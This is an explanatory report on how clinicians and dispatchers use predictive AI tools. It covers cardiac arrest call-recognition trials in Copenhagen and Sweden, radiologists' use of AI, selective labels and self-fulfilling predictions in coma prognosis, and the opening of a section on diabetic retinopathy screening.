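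The software and the dispatchers mostly missed the same arrests. The software caught 117 that the dispatchers missed, but the dispatchers caught only 10 that the software missed. A perfect combination of the two would have caught 85% of the arrests, hardly more than the software alone. Dispatchers raised fewer false alarms, and Blomberg and colleagues concluded that the software should support them and not send ambulances by itself.

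### The randomized trial

Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the alerts on live calls between September 2018 and December 2019. The software processed only 169,049 calls, about three quarters of the total, because the servers were too small and kept failing. Whenever it flagged a possible arrest, a random number generator determined whether the dispatcher saw the alert. The system also recorded the time of hidden alerts.

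The researchers randomized 5,242 calls in this way. They then used the Danish Cardiac Arrest Registry to find out which patients really had an arrest, and left out cases such as those where someone had started resuscitation before calling. That left 654 calls:

| | Alert shown | Alert hidden |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Confirmed arrests | 318 | 336 |
| Recognized by the dispatcher | 296 (93.1%) | 304 (90.5%) |
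| Average time until the software suspected an arrest | 83 seconds | 80 seconds |
| Average time until the dispatcher recognized it | 103 seconds | 102 seconds |
| Dispatcher began instructions for chest compressions | 206 (64.8%) | 208 (61.9%) |

None of the differences in what dispatchers did was statistically significant. Yet the software was more sensitive than its users, and performed almost exactly as it had on the old recordings:

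| | Software, 2014 calls | Dispatchers, 2014 calls | Software, trial period | Dispatchers, trial period |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 84.1% | 72.5% | 85.0% | 77.5% |
| Specificity | 97.3% | 98.8% | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 20.9% | 33.0% | 17.8% | 55.8% |

### Why the alerts changed so little

The trial had little room to show a benefit, which partly explains its result. It could include only arrests that the software had flagged, and these tend to be easier to recognize. In the 2014 recordings, dispatchers recognized 72% of all arrests but 85% of those that the software also recognized. In the trial, they recognized 90.5% when they saw no alert. The researchers had chosen the size of the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but recognition could rise by at most 9.5.

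The result is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it first appears. Dispatchers missed 9.5% of the arrests without the alert and 6.9% with it. By the standard formula, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1.6 points worse to 6.8 points better, so the alerts could have done nothing or prevented most of the misses. A trial would need roughly 1,700 confirmed arrests in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true improvement of 2.6 points.

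Even so, dispatchers did not follow the alerts closely. They missed 22 arrests even though an alert was on the screen. If they would otherwise have missed 9.5% of the 318 arrests, or about 30, the alerts helped them recognize only about eight more.

Timing explains some of this. The software was on average only about 20 seconds ahead of the dispatchers, who may already have been close to recognizing the arrest. But dispatchers who were shown the alert made little use of that lead. They recognized the arrest 20 seconds after the software first suspected it, compared with 22 seconds when the alert was hidden. Timing also doesn't explain why some dispatchers saw an alert and never recognized the arrest.

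False alarms are a better explanation. About 82% of the alerts were wrong, and the problem is more likely to have been that an alert was seldom right when it contradicted the dispatcher. The number of interruptions is unlikely to have worn dispatchers down, because the whole centre had only about five visible alerts a day.

Across both groups in the trial, the software produced 4,283 false alerts. Dispatchers sent a full cardiac arrest response to about two thirds of those calls anyway, and a lesser response to the other 1,519. They also failed to recognize 54 real arrests that the software had flagged. As a rough estimate, when the software flagged an arrest and the dispatcher did not suspect one, the dispatcher was right about 28 times as often as the software.

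A dispatcher handling one call at a time sees a tool that is almost always wrong when they disagree with it, but ignoring every such alert could still be the wrong policy. By the threshold rule used for ADNEX, the ovarian tumour model, following every alert is worthwhile if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending a needless emergency response. Many people would accept that ratio, especially as full compliance would have raised emergency ambulance dispatches by only 2.7%.

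Hildt thinks the lack of an explanation may also have played an essential role, along with poor training and lack of trust, but notes that no study has examined why dispatchers ignored the alerts. Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. In *When Performance is not Enough* (Roller, Budde and colleagues, 2022), eight doctors estimated which kidney transplant patients would develop a serious infection within 90 days. Their AUC was 0.63 without help and 0.62 with a dashboard that showed a model's risk score and the factors behind it. The model alone scored 0.72. Junior doctors improved with the dashboard and senior doctors got worse, though with four doctors in each group this could easily be due to chance.

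Finally, dispatchers were free to ignore the alert. If they accepted it, the protocol told them to send an ambulance and a vehicle with a doctor immediately. Asking the caller another question would have used fewer resources when an alert was doubtful. But dispatchers had already asked about breathing in 93% of the 2014 arrests that only the software caught, so a reminder to ask might not have helped much. They probably needed help interpreting the caller's answer.

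Better recognition would also have solved only part of the problem. In the group with visible alerts, dispatchers recognized 90 arrests without starting instructions for chest compressions, about four times the number they failed to recognize. Some callers may not have needed instructions, since 28% worked in health care, but the alert did not help the rest.

The limited room for improvement and the many false alarms explain most of the result. Better explanations or training might have helped, but the trial gives no direct evidence that they would.

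### Dispatch centres since the trial

Later studies have mostly repeated the finding that software can recognize arrests quickly. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation* (Puticiu, Pop and colleagues, 2025) reports an analysis of 851 calls in which software recognized 36% of arrests within the first minute, compared with 25% for dispatchers. It also describes the Copenhagen trial as further validation of real-time support. That description is too generous, because the alerts in the trial made no significant difference.

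*Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reviews 18 studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. Researchers had built models to choose ambulance routes, sort road accidents by severity and predict when a drone could deliver a defibrillator before an ambulance arrived. Eleven studies developed a model and tested it on past data, but none of these used independent data from elsewhere. Only two of the 18 were randomized trials. The review also covers a 2023 analysis of errors by the Copenhagen system, whose positive predictive value was still only 17%. Misleading descriptions, reports of normal breathing and language barriers were common reasons for missed arrests.

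The other randomized trial is more encouraging. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at two Swedish dispatch centres between 2021 and 2024. The tool was for use when an ambulance became free and two or more low-priority patients were waiting. The dispatcher selected the patients on the screen and pressed a button. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score, in red if the model's confidence was high and in orange if it was not.

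The researchers counted a decision as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient who turned out to have the highest NEWS, the early warning score that hospitals use on wards. These were the results for 1,245 decisions:

| Who chose the patient | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Random choice | 55.7% |
| Dispatchers without the tool | 62.5% |
| Dispatchers with the tool | 68.3% |
| The tool, if dispatchers had always followed it | 72.2% |

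Dispatchers chose the patient with the highest risk score 81% of the time when they could see the recommendation and 54% of the time when they could not. The median time from pressing the button to sending the ambulance was 96 seconds with a recommendation and 202 seconds without one.

The improvement is only just statistically significant, and Spangler and colleagues warn that a different random seed in the method used to fill in missing vital signs can make it non-significant. The group with recommendations also had more decisions (660 versus 585), perhaps because dispatchers who got no recommendation tried again. Lee and colleagues rate the trial at high risk of bias. The trial also measured who got the first ambulance, which doesn't show that patients did better.

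The large change in behaviour is harder to dismiss. Dispatchers may have used this tool partly because it gave them an answer to a question they had just asked, before they had decided. Following it also took few extra resources, because one of the patients was going to get the ambulance anyway. By contrast, a Copenhagen dispatcher who followed a false alert sent an ambulance and a doctor to someone who might not need them.

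### Too little trust and too much

The Copenhagen case looks like under-use, in which people give a machine's output too little weight. Automation bias is the opposite error, giving it too much. The same person can accept a wrong answer in one case and reject a right one in the next, so telling users to trust the software more may replace one error with the other.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) studied 227 professional radiologists as they read chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw the X-ray alone, or with an AI's estimated probabilities, the patient's clinical history, or both. The researchers judged each answer against the combined opinion of five experienced specialists.

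The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but showing them its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average, even though their answers moved towards the AI's. Seeing the predictions improved accuracy when the predictions were confident and reduced it when they were uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure, but made those who were confident less accurate. Seeing the clinical history, which the AI did not have, did improve the radiologists' accuracy.

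Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes, which a made-up example can illustrate. Suppose that 10% of patients have a disease, so the odds are 1 to 9. The radiologist sees a shadow on the X-ray and judges that it multiplies the odds by four, which gives 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. The AI's result, taken by itself, would multiply the odds by nine. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the correct odds are 36 to 9, or an 80% chance. A radiologist who under-uses the AI by giving its result half the proper weight multiplies the odds by three, the square root of nine, and arrives at 57%.

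The other mistake is to treat the AI's result as independent evidence when it isn't. The AI may be responding to the same shadow the radiologist has already seen, in which case its result might justify multiplying the odds by only 1.5, which gives a probability of 40%. A radiologist who multiplies by nine counts the shadow twice and ends up at 80%.

The difference matters because under-use alone only wastes some of the AI's information. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, in their model, people whose only mistake is under-use still do better with AI help than without it. Double counting can make people do worse than they would without AI help. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included both errors.

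### What happens across many experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled more than 100 experimental studies, mostly of older kinds of AI. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. Combinations outperformed the better of the two when that was the human, and underperformed it when that was the AI.

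Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, using software agents to search for studies, read them and extract the numbers. By October 2026 it covered 420 papers, nearly all of them new. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but did worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because most experiments did not measure the AI alone.

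The new analysis excludes simple predictive models, so on its own it provides little evidence about risk scores. It is useful here because the same pattern appears in two almost separate sets of experiments with different technology. The shortfall may be somewhat exaggerated, because selecting whichever partner scored higher in each experiment also selects for good luck. The Swedish trial fits the pattern closely, since the tool made dispatchers better, but they would have done better still by always following it.

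### How users change with repeated exposure

Most experiments measure a short period of use, and people may treat a tool differently after a thousand cases. They may stop checking it, stop reading its alerts or learn when it is reliable. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomized trials of algorithmic help and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. They propose measuring four effects. Suppose that dispatchers make the following share of decisions correctly one year into a trial:

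| Experience with the tool | Correct |
| --- | --- |
| Never had it | 60% |
| Using it today for the first time | 70% |
| Have used it all year | 66% |
| Used it all year, but lost it today | 55% |

The immediate effect is a gain of 10 points (70 − 60). The habituation effect is a loss of 4 (66 − 70), perhaps because users have become careless. These add up to the global effect, a gain of 6, which is what a hospital or dispatch centre would see after a year. The skilling effect is a loss of 5 (55 − 60), so people have become worse at working without the tool. A trial that reported only the 6-point gain would leave out both losses.

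Wang and Baiocchi recommend measuring all four effects by giving the tool to some people throughout, never giving it to others, and adding or removing it at different times for the rest. Blomberg and colleagues instead randomized calls in Copenhagen, so the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts. They acknowledge that anything dispatchers learned from the tool could have helped both groups and hidden some of its benefit. The same could have happened with staff in the CoMET trial on the heart ward.

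Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, describe other ways a trial can change the behaviour it measures. They model the chance that a judge follows a recommendation that contradicts the judge's own view. In one version, this chance rises with the share of earlier cases in which the judge saw a recommendation. In another, it falls as more people are labelled "high risk", because the judge can respond to only a limited number. In a third, it falls with each error the judge notices.

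These are assumptions about behaviour, not measurements, but all are plausible for Copenhagen. Half the alerts were hidden and the software was down for a quarter of the calls, so dispatchers saw an alert in fewer than four in ten of the calls that would have triggered one in a fully working system. They could not make the alerts part of their routine or treat the absence of one as reassuring. Most of the alerts they saw were wrong.

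The Swedish trial is one of the few sources of long-term data. Over nearly four years, Spangler and colleagues found no significant change in how often dispatchers followed the tool, and no sign that dispatchers got better at making decisions without it. But they estimated that the odds of following the tool fell by 2% a month, with a confidence interval that only just included no change. That rate would reduce the odds by more than a fifth in a year, so this is weak evidence that trust stayed the same.

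### When people and software together beat both

For a combination to beat both partners, each must get some cases right that the other gets wrong, and the person must usually know whom to believe. Suppose that the human alone is right in c cases and the machine alone in d cases, and that the person settles a share s of these disagreements correctly. If they never spoil a case on which both were right, the combination beats both partners when

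s × (c + d) > the larger of c and d

In the 2014 Copenhagen recordings, dispatchers recognized 10 cardiac arrests that the software missed, and the software recognized 117 that dispatchers missed. To recognize more arrests than the software alone, dispatchers using it would have had to settle more than 92% of these disagreements correctly, nearly always by giving up their own view. If dispatchers and software had each recognized 60 arrests that the other missed, settling more than 50% correctly would have been enough.

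This may also explain why Vaccaro and colleagues found gains mainly where humans were stronger than the machine. In those cases, people who tend to keep their own answers already match the better of the two, and a few good corrections from the machine let them exceed it. When the machine is much stronger, people with the same habit lose most of its advantage.

Combining a human with a machine is more promising when the human has useful information that the machine lacks, as the radiologists did with the clinical history. A signal of the machine's confidence should also help, but it did not in Sweden. Dispatchers followed the tool's choice about equally often when it was confident (82%) and when it was not (80%), although it was right 78.5% of the time when confident and 67.4% when not.

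Dividing the work avoids some of these difficulties. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. The combinations also improved more on human performance when the AI explained its answer. Both results are only associations, since experiments with these features may differ in other ways. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that most of their X-ray cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone, a form of deferral. Many more cases would be worth giving to radiologists with AI help if they combined the evidence correctly. Practice alone may not teach them to do so, since Swedish dispatchers barely responded to a colour-coded confidence signal that they had for nearly four years.

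## Predicting recovery after cardiac arrest

In Copenhagen, researchers could check afterwards which patients had had a cardiac arrest, so they could count the mistakes made by the dispatchers and by the software. Researchers often can't do this for the next big decision in such a patient's care. If the heart starts again but the patient stays in a coma, doctors have to judge whether the brain will recover, and a wrong judgment may never be discovered.

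### The decision and the missing outcome

Mayli Mertens and co-authors describe a typical case in *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?* (2022). Hans, 62, survives a cardiac arrest but does not wake up. Over the next few days, tests suggest severe brain damage. His doctors and family agree to withdraw life-sustaining therapy (stopping ventilation or other support when recovery looks very unlikely), and Hans dies. The decision may well have been right, but if the prognosis was wrong, nobody will ever find out.

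More than 150,000 Americans a year are admitted to the hospital after resuscitation from cardiac arrest, and about 70% of them die there. According to *Combination strategy for prognostication in patients undergoing post-resuscitation care after cardiac arrest*, withdrawal of life support after a poor prognosis is the most common cause of death at this stage.

Guidelines recommend that doctors wait at least 72 hours before predicting the outcome, because most patients who wake up do so by then. *Guidelines for Neuroprognostication in Comatose Adult Survivors of Cardiac Arrest* puts the share at 64% to 88% among patients who were not cooled to protect the brain. The 2025 European guidelines also require at least two tests that point to a poor outcome, and longer observation if the results are unclear, according to the review *The neurological phoenix*. The tests include eye reflexes, brain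 scans, recordings of the brain's electrical activity and blood markers of nerve damage.

In practice, doctors can withdraw life support much sooner. Lagebrant's *Feasibility study of predicting functional outcome after cardiac arrest* analysed a large international trial in which some patients had a formal assessment of their prognosis. Doctors withdrew support at a median of 53 hours from patients who had not been assessed and 141 hours from those who had, although more of the withdrawals without an assessment were for reasons other than brain damage.

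All this makes it hard to train a model to predict recovery. Training requires a label for each past patient, but doctors' decisions determine which labels exist. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and lenders also face it with the applicants they turn away.

Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) argue in *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* that some missing labels cannot be known, and that there is no principled way to choose among the methods of filling them in. They call this label indeterminacy. No further test could show whether Hans would have woken up. A developer can make an assumption about patients like him, but other assumptions may be just as defensible and lead to a different model.

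### Ten ways to fill in the labels

Schoeffer and his co-authors used the records of 2,676 patients at an American academic hospital to test how much the choice matters. They defined recovery as being able to follow spoken commands and leaving hospital alive. The outcome was known for 1,026 patients, who either recovered or failed to recover despite full support. Doctors withdrew life-sustaining therapy from the other 1,650 (62%), so no one can know whether they would have recovered with full support.

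The researchers also had very unusual data from a panel of 38 leading specialists who had reviewed patients from this withdrawal group. The specialists estimated each patient's chance of recovery if support had continued, on a seven-point scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". For 1,428 patients, the researchers had ratings from three specialists.

They then built ten models that differed only in how they handled the withdrawal group. The methods fall into four families.

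Two methods train only on patients with known outcomes. The simpler one assumes that these patients are representative, but they are not, because doctors withdrew support from patients who looked worse. The other tries to correct for this by weighting. If doctors continued support for only one in ten patients of a certain kind, that one patient counts ten times. Weighting fails if doctors never continued support for some kinds of patient, or if they based decisions on information missing from the records, such as what the family told them, and both happened at this hospital.

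Two more methods fill in the missing labels from the hospital's own records. The first, which is usual in medical research, assumes that every withdrawal of life support was correct and labels those patients "no recovery". This is an odd assumption to build into a tool meant to improve those decisions. The second copies the label of the most similar patient with a known outcome. It assumes that a similar enough patient exists and that the software measures similarity in a way that matters for recovery.

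The model can use all three experts' ratings by learning from each one separately, from their average, or from the highest. Using the highest makes sense if doctors tend to give up too early, but it assumes that the most optimistic expert is always right.

The last three methods use ratings only when the experts agreed about whether the chance was above 1%. One uses agreement in either direction, another uses only agreement that the chance was 1% or less, and the third adds weighting to that. All three assume that experts who agree are correct.

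The researchers tested the models on patients with known outcomes who were not in the training data. They also counted the patients in the withdrawal group whose predicted chance of recovery was 1% or less, a threshold doctors often use when considering withdrawal.

| How the model handles the withdrawal group | AUC on known outcomes | Share of the withdrawal group at 1% or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
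| Leaves it out | 0.925 | 30.1% |
| Leaves it out, with weighting | 0.925 | 31.0% |
| Assumes nobody would have recovered | 0.925 | 52.0% |
| Copies the most similar patient | 0.924 | 23.4% |
| Uses every expert rating | 0.927 | 6.7% |
| Uses the average rating | 0.927 | 6.9% |
| Uses the highest rating | 0.926 | 0.6% |
| Uses ratings where experts agree | 0.926 | 10.9% |
| Uses only agreement on 1% or less | 0.924 | 43.9% |
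| The same, with weighting | 0.921 | 42.7% |

The ten models perform equally well by the usual measure, but one would support withdrawing life-sustaining treatment from about 10 of the 1,650 patients and another from about 858.

The lowest figure is a little unfair because the researchers converted each rating to the top of its range, so an expert who chose "1% to 5%" counted as saying 5%. Taking the highest of three numbers then leaves very few patients at 1% or less. But without the model that takes the highest number, the range would still be 6.7% to 52.0%, and the 52.0% comes from the assumption that medical researchers make most often.

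For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one model gave a chance of recovery of 1% or less and another gave more than 10%. Many of these conflicts involve the model that copies the most similar patient, which is arguably crude, but the two simplest approaches also conflict. For 111 patients, the model that assumes nobody would have recovered gave 1% or less, while the model that leaves the group out gave more than 10%.

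### Why recalibration and more data do not settle it

Models with similar test results can give different predictions for the patients whose treatment is being decided. Suppose 100 patients have the same worrying pattern of brain activity. Doctors withdraw support from 90 of them and continue it for 10, one of whom recovers. A model that leaves out the 90 estimates the chance of recovery at 10%. A model that assumes none of the 90 would have recovered estimates it at 1%. If experts give each of the 90 a 3% chance, a model that uses their ratings estimates it at 3.7%.

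At a threshold of 1%, the second model supports withdrawal and the other two do not. Only the 10 patients with known outcomes can be used to test the models, and all three models may rank these patients below those with healthier brain activity. The models could then have identical AUCs.

Developers often recalibrate forecasts that are too high or too low, adjusting the model's probabilities until they match what happened. Here, the only outcomes they can use are those of the 10 patients whose treatment continued. Recalibration would push every model towards 10%, which assumes that the other 90 patients had the same chances.

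Recalibration also can't make the ten models agree, because they rank patients differently and recalibration doesn't change a model's ranking. The model that leaves out the withdrawal group gave 76 patients a 1% or lower chance of recovery when the similar-patient model gave them more than 10%. Another 25 patients got more than 10% from the first model and 1% or less from the second. Across all ten models, 74 patients were in the bottom third for one model and the top third for another.

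More records of the same kind don't help either. With 10,000 patients in the example instead of 100, doctors would withdraw support from 9,000, and 100 of the remaining 1,000 would recover. The three models would still estimate 10%, 1% and 3.7%, only more precisely.

Data from places where doctors rarely withdraw life support could help more. In *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026) followed 101 patients who were still in a coma three days after their cardiac arrest, at eight German hospitals. None had life support withdrawn in the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. A single test could mislead. Of the 29 patients who had an eye-reflex test in the first week and later did well, 5 had shown no reflexes. But no patient with two or more bad results within 14 days had a good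 outcome.

This is reassuring about the guidelines, and it suggests that the choice of labels matters most for patients whose results are mixed or early. But the study was small. It included at most 33 patients with good outcomes, so the true share of recovering patients who get two bad results could be as high as about 9%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take roughly 300 patients who recovered. Goetze and colleagues also had to exclude 39 patients because doctors withdrew support early. Those patients looked at least as ill as the ones who did badly, so including them might not have changed the result, though nobody can check this.

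### When a prediction brings about its own outcome

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to cause the outcome it predicts, and so looks accurate. In coma care, this can start before anyone builds a model. If doctors believe a certain test result means no recovery, they withdraw life support from patients who have it, and those patients die. A model trained on these deaths then predicts a very low chance of recovery for the next patient with that result, and doctors withdraw life support again.

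*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, by Wouter van Amsterdam and co-authors, shows how well such a model can score. In its example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. Because the treatment has side effects, the hospital decides to reserve it for those likely to live longest. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them, even though theirs are the tumours that respond to radiotherapy.

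With made-up numbers for 100 patients of each kind, the result could look like this:

| | Survivors with slow tumours | Survivors with fast tumours | AUC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hospital treats everyone | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Hospital treats only slow tumours | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.71 |

When a model has only two possible outputs, its AUC is the average of sensitivity and specificity. Here the model predicts survival for patients with slow tumours. Before the new policy, 60 of the 100 survivors had slow tumours and 60 of the 100 who died had fast ones, so the AUC was (0.60 + 0.60)/2 = 0.60. After the policy caused 20 more deaths, 60 of the 80 survivors had slow tumours and 80 of the 120 who died had fast ones, so the AUC rose to (0.75 + 0.67)/2 = 0.71.

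A helpful model's AUC can also fall because the model works. When a DeepCARS alert prevents an arrest, for instance, the alert counts as a false alarm. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might keep the harmful cancer model and get rid of a useful alarm.

A calibration check would show that something had changed in the cancer example, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it has made no difference to outcomes. Either treatment stayed the same, or it changed only for patients whom the change neither helped nor harmed. Many experts recommend updating a model when its accuracy drifts, but updating this one would lower its prediction for fast tumours to 20%, making the decision not to treat them look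 even more sensible.

The proofs cover only a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. Coma care doesn't fit this case, because doctors were already withdrawing support from some patients and not others. Wrong forecasts are also harder to detect in coma care. Patients almost always die after withdrawal, so a forecast of "no recovery" that leads to withdrawal will nearly always look correct. By contrast, patients with fast tumours sometimes survive without radiotherapy, and those survivors count against the model.

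A fixed rule can also prevent doctors from noticing that treatment has improved. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* gives the example of a hospital that offers ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, only to patients with at least a 10% predicted chance of survival. The model might put people who have had a stem-cell transplant below that threshold. Even if better machines would now save many of them, the hospital would not find out, because it would not offer them ECMO.

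Some self-fulfilling predictions do no harm. If Hans would never have woken up, withdrawing treatment changed only how he died. In *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine*, Mertens points out that such predictions still prevent doctors from learning, because the record looks the same whether the forecast was correct or a fatal mistake.

### How many patients might have recovered?

The best available estimate comes from the full study of the expert panel, *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest Who Die After Limitations* (Elmer, Coppler and colleagues, 2025), carried out at the University of Pittsburgh. The study covered 2,391 patients who were in a coma after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 (26%) regained consciousness and left hospital alive, 340 had a known poor outcome, and 1,431 had an uncertain one. Without assumptions about the uncertain group, the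 records show only that between 26% and 86% of patients could have recovered.

The timing suggests that some doctors may have withdrawn life support too soon. A quarter of the withdrawals made because doctors expected poor brain recovery came within 37 hours of the arrest, yet a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up.

Groups of three or four experts met by video for an hour at a time. They saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and recordings, asked questions, and then gave their estimates independently. The whole exercise took 1,032 hours of expert time. This table shows how often the experts in a group agreed, depending on where one draws the line:

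| Chance of recovery | All experts below it | Experts split | All experts at or above it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 518 (36%) | 686 (48%) | 227 (16%) |
| 5% | 988 (69%) | 373 (26%) | 70 (5%) |
| 10% | 1,228 (86%) | 185 (13%) | 18 (1%) |

The paper's main finding is that at least one expert estimated a 1% or greater chance of recovery in 913 cases (64%). This is a rather generous count, because adding experts can only make it more likely that one of them is optimistic. Most of the estimated chances were also small, with the typical estimate below 1%, so the figure does not mean that two thirds of these patients would have lived.

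The group also included 564 patients who died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. The researchers counted these patients' outcomes as uncertain because doctors might have withheld treatments such as dialysis without recording the decision.

Even so, the results make it hard to defend labelling every such patient "no recovery". In 227 cases, every expert thought the patient had at least a 1% chance of recovery. In nearly half the cases, leading specialists with the same information disagreed about whether the patient's chance was above or below the usual threshold.

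The experts' estimates may not be accurate. Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, and no expert gave any of them less than a 25% chance of recovery. This was probably an easy test, because the experts saw information from each patient's whole hospital stay. When experts rated 34 cases again at least a year later, they usually gave the same rating, which shows consistency but not accuracy. They also knew that the patients in the uncertain group had died. They had built their expertise in hospitals where withdrawing life support hides mistaken predictions, so they may share the pessimism that the study was meant to detect.

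Families may reasonably choose to withdraw life support even when the patient has a chance of recovery, because the patient would not have wanted to live with severe disability or go through weeks of intensive care. Radboudumc's *bias in research on neuroprognostication*, a news item from a Dutch university hospital, reports that clinicians regard self-fulfilling predictions as unavoidable, because the alternative would keep some patients alive in conditions that they would never have accepted. But a family making this choice needs to know whether the chance of recovery is nearer 1% or 10%.

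### Predicting something that can be known

Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that developers predict something useful that has a knowable answer, instead of recovery itself. One candidate is how experts judged similar patients. A screen might show the doctor that, for patients like this one, two-thirds of experts typically put the chance of recovery below 1% and the other third put it between 5% and 10%. Developers could test that forecast by asking new experts to judge new patients.

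Their other main suggestion is to show the uncertainty that a single score hides. The software could report whether experts tended to agree about similar cases, or run several models trained with different labels and show how much their forecasts differ. A large difference could prompt a second opinion, or make the system withhold its forecast and leave the case to people (a form of deferral). They also want developers to report how they filled in the labels, why they chose that method, and which assumptions they could not check.

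The reporting proposal requires little effort and should be uncontroversial. A hospital that sees only an AUC of 0.92 cannot tell whether the model is built on the assumption that every past decision to withdraw life support was correct.

Predicting expert judgment is riskier. It replaces an unanswerable question with one that experts can answer, but their answers are useful only if they are good judges of recovery. If they are too pessimistic, the software will spread their pessimism while passing every test. Users may also mistake "experts would say 1%" for "the chance is 1%". Schoeffer et al. warn that doctors' criteria for the decision could drift unless developers explain clearly what the system predicts.

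Showing disagreement seems safer, but it could create a lot of work. If doctors had to get a second opinion whenever one model gave 1% or less and another gave more than 10%, they would need one for about one in five patients in the withdrawal group. If they had to get one whenever experts disagreed about whether a patient was above or below the 1% line, they would need one for nearly half. A small hospital may not have a second specialist to ask. Doctors may also not respond well to signs of uncertainty, since the Swedish dispatchers hardly reacted to the colour that showed how confident their tool was.

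These designs are largely untested. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* uses past records to demonstrate the problem, but it does not test whether doctors make better decisions with any of the alternatives.

### Doctors have to forecast anyway

Without a model, doctors still have to tell Hans's family what to expect, and they learn from the same distorted record as the model. When a patient dies after doctors withdraw life support, the death seems to confirm the forecast. An imperfect model could therefore still improve on unaided judgment.

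There is some evidence for this. In *Predicting survival and neurological outcome in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using machine learning* (2023), 17 hospital doctors estimated the chance of survival in four cardiac arrest scenarios. Their answers differed from the recorded survival rates and the model's predictions by up to a factor of three. In *Development of an artificial intelligence bacteremia prediction model* (2023), 20 emergency doctors estimated which patients had bacteria in their blood. The doctors' AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.70 when they saw the predictions of an imperfect model, which had an AUC of 0.77. As in many experiments on people and AI, the doctors improved but still did worse than the model.

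The blood infection result is encouraging, but researchers could tell whether the model had moved doctors in the right direction only because a laboratory test showed who had bacteria in their blood. There is no equivalent test for the withdrawal group, so if a model lowers a doctor's estimate of the chance of recovery from 5% to 1%, researchers can't tell whether it is correcting a mistake or causing one.

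*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) makes the more modest argument that the software's forecasts might be no more problematic than doctors' own self-fulfilling ones if developers give less weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced. But giving no weight to the group whose life support was withdrawn is the first of the ten methods above, and it assumes that the remaining patients are representative. Giving the withdrawal group a little weight is a compromise between doubtful assumptions. A shared model could also do more damage than one doctor's mistaken belief, because all the hospitals that use it would make the same mistake. When doctors disagree, some continue support for patients whom others would give up on, and everybody learns from those patients' outcomes.

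A randomized trial could show whether a model helps without anyone having to know whether a particular patient would have woken up. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend giving a prediction model to some caregivers, chosen at random, and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. Besides recoveries, the trial would have to count how many patients survived without regaining consciousness and measure how long patients spent in intensive care, because a model that simply persuaded doctors never to withdraw support would probably increase the number of recoveries too.

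## Diabetic retinopathy screening in Thai clinics

Screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease caused by diabetes, has fairly dependable labels because a specialist can check a diagnosis made from a photograph of the eye, whereas nobody can check a forecast about a coma patient who has died. The next step is also obvious, since a patient who may have serious disease should see an eye specialist. Google built a very accurate screening system and tried it in Thai clinics, where most of the problems had little to do with how well it read the photographs.

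### From photograph to treatment

Diabetes damages the small blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, causing them to leak or become blocked. In the most advanced stage, proliferative retinopathy, fragile new vessels grow and may bleed into the eye. Fluid can also build up in the centre of the retina, a condition called macular oedema. Google (2025) estimates that a third of people with diabetes develop retinopathy.

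Most people with diabetic retinopathy notice nothing until the damage is advanced, so doctors have to screen people who still see well. About half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative disease go blind within five years (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025, *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*). Laser treatment or injections make this much less likely. England started a national screening programme in 2003 that relied on human graders. By 2009–10, retinopathy was no longer the leading cause of certified blindness among working-age adults there, according to Retinal Physician, a journal for eye specialists.

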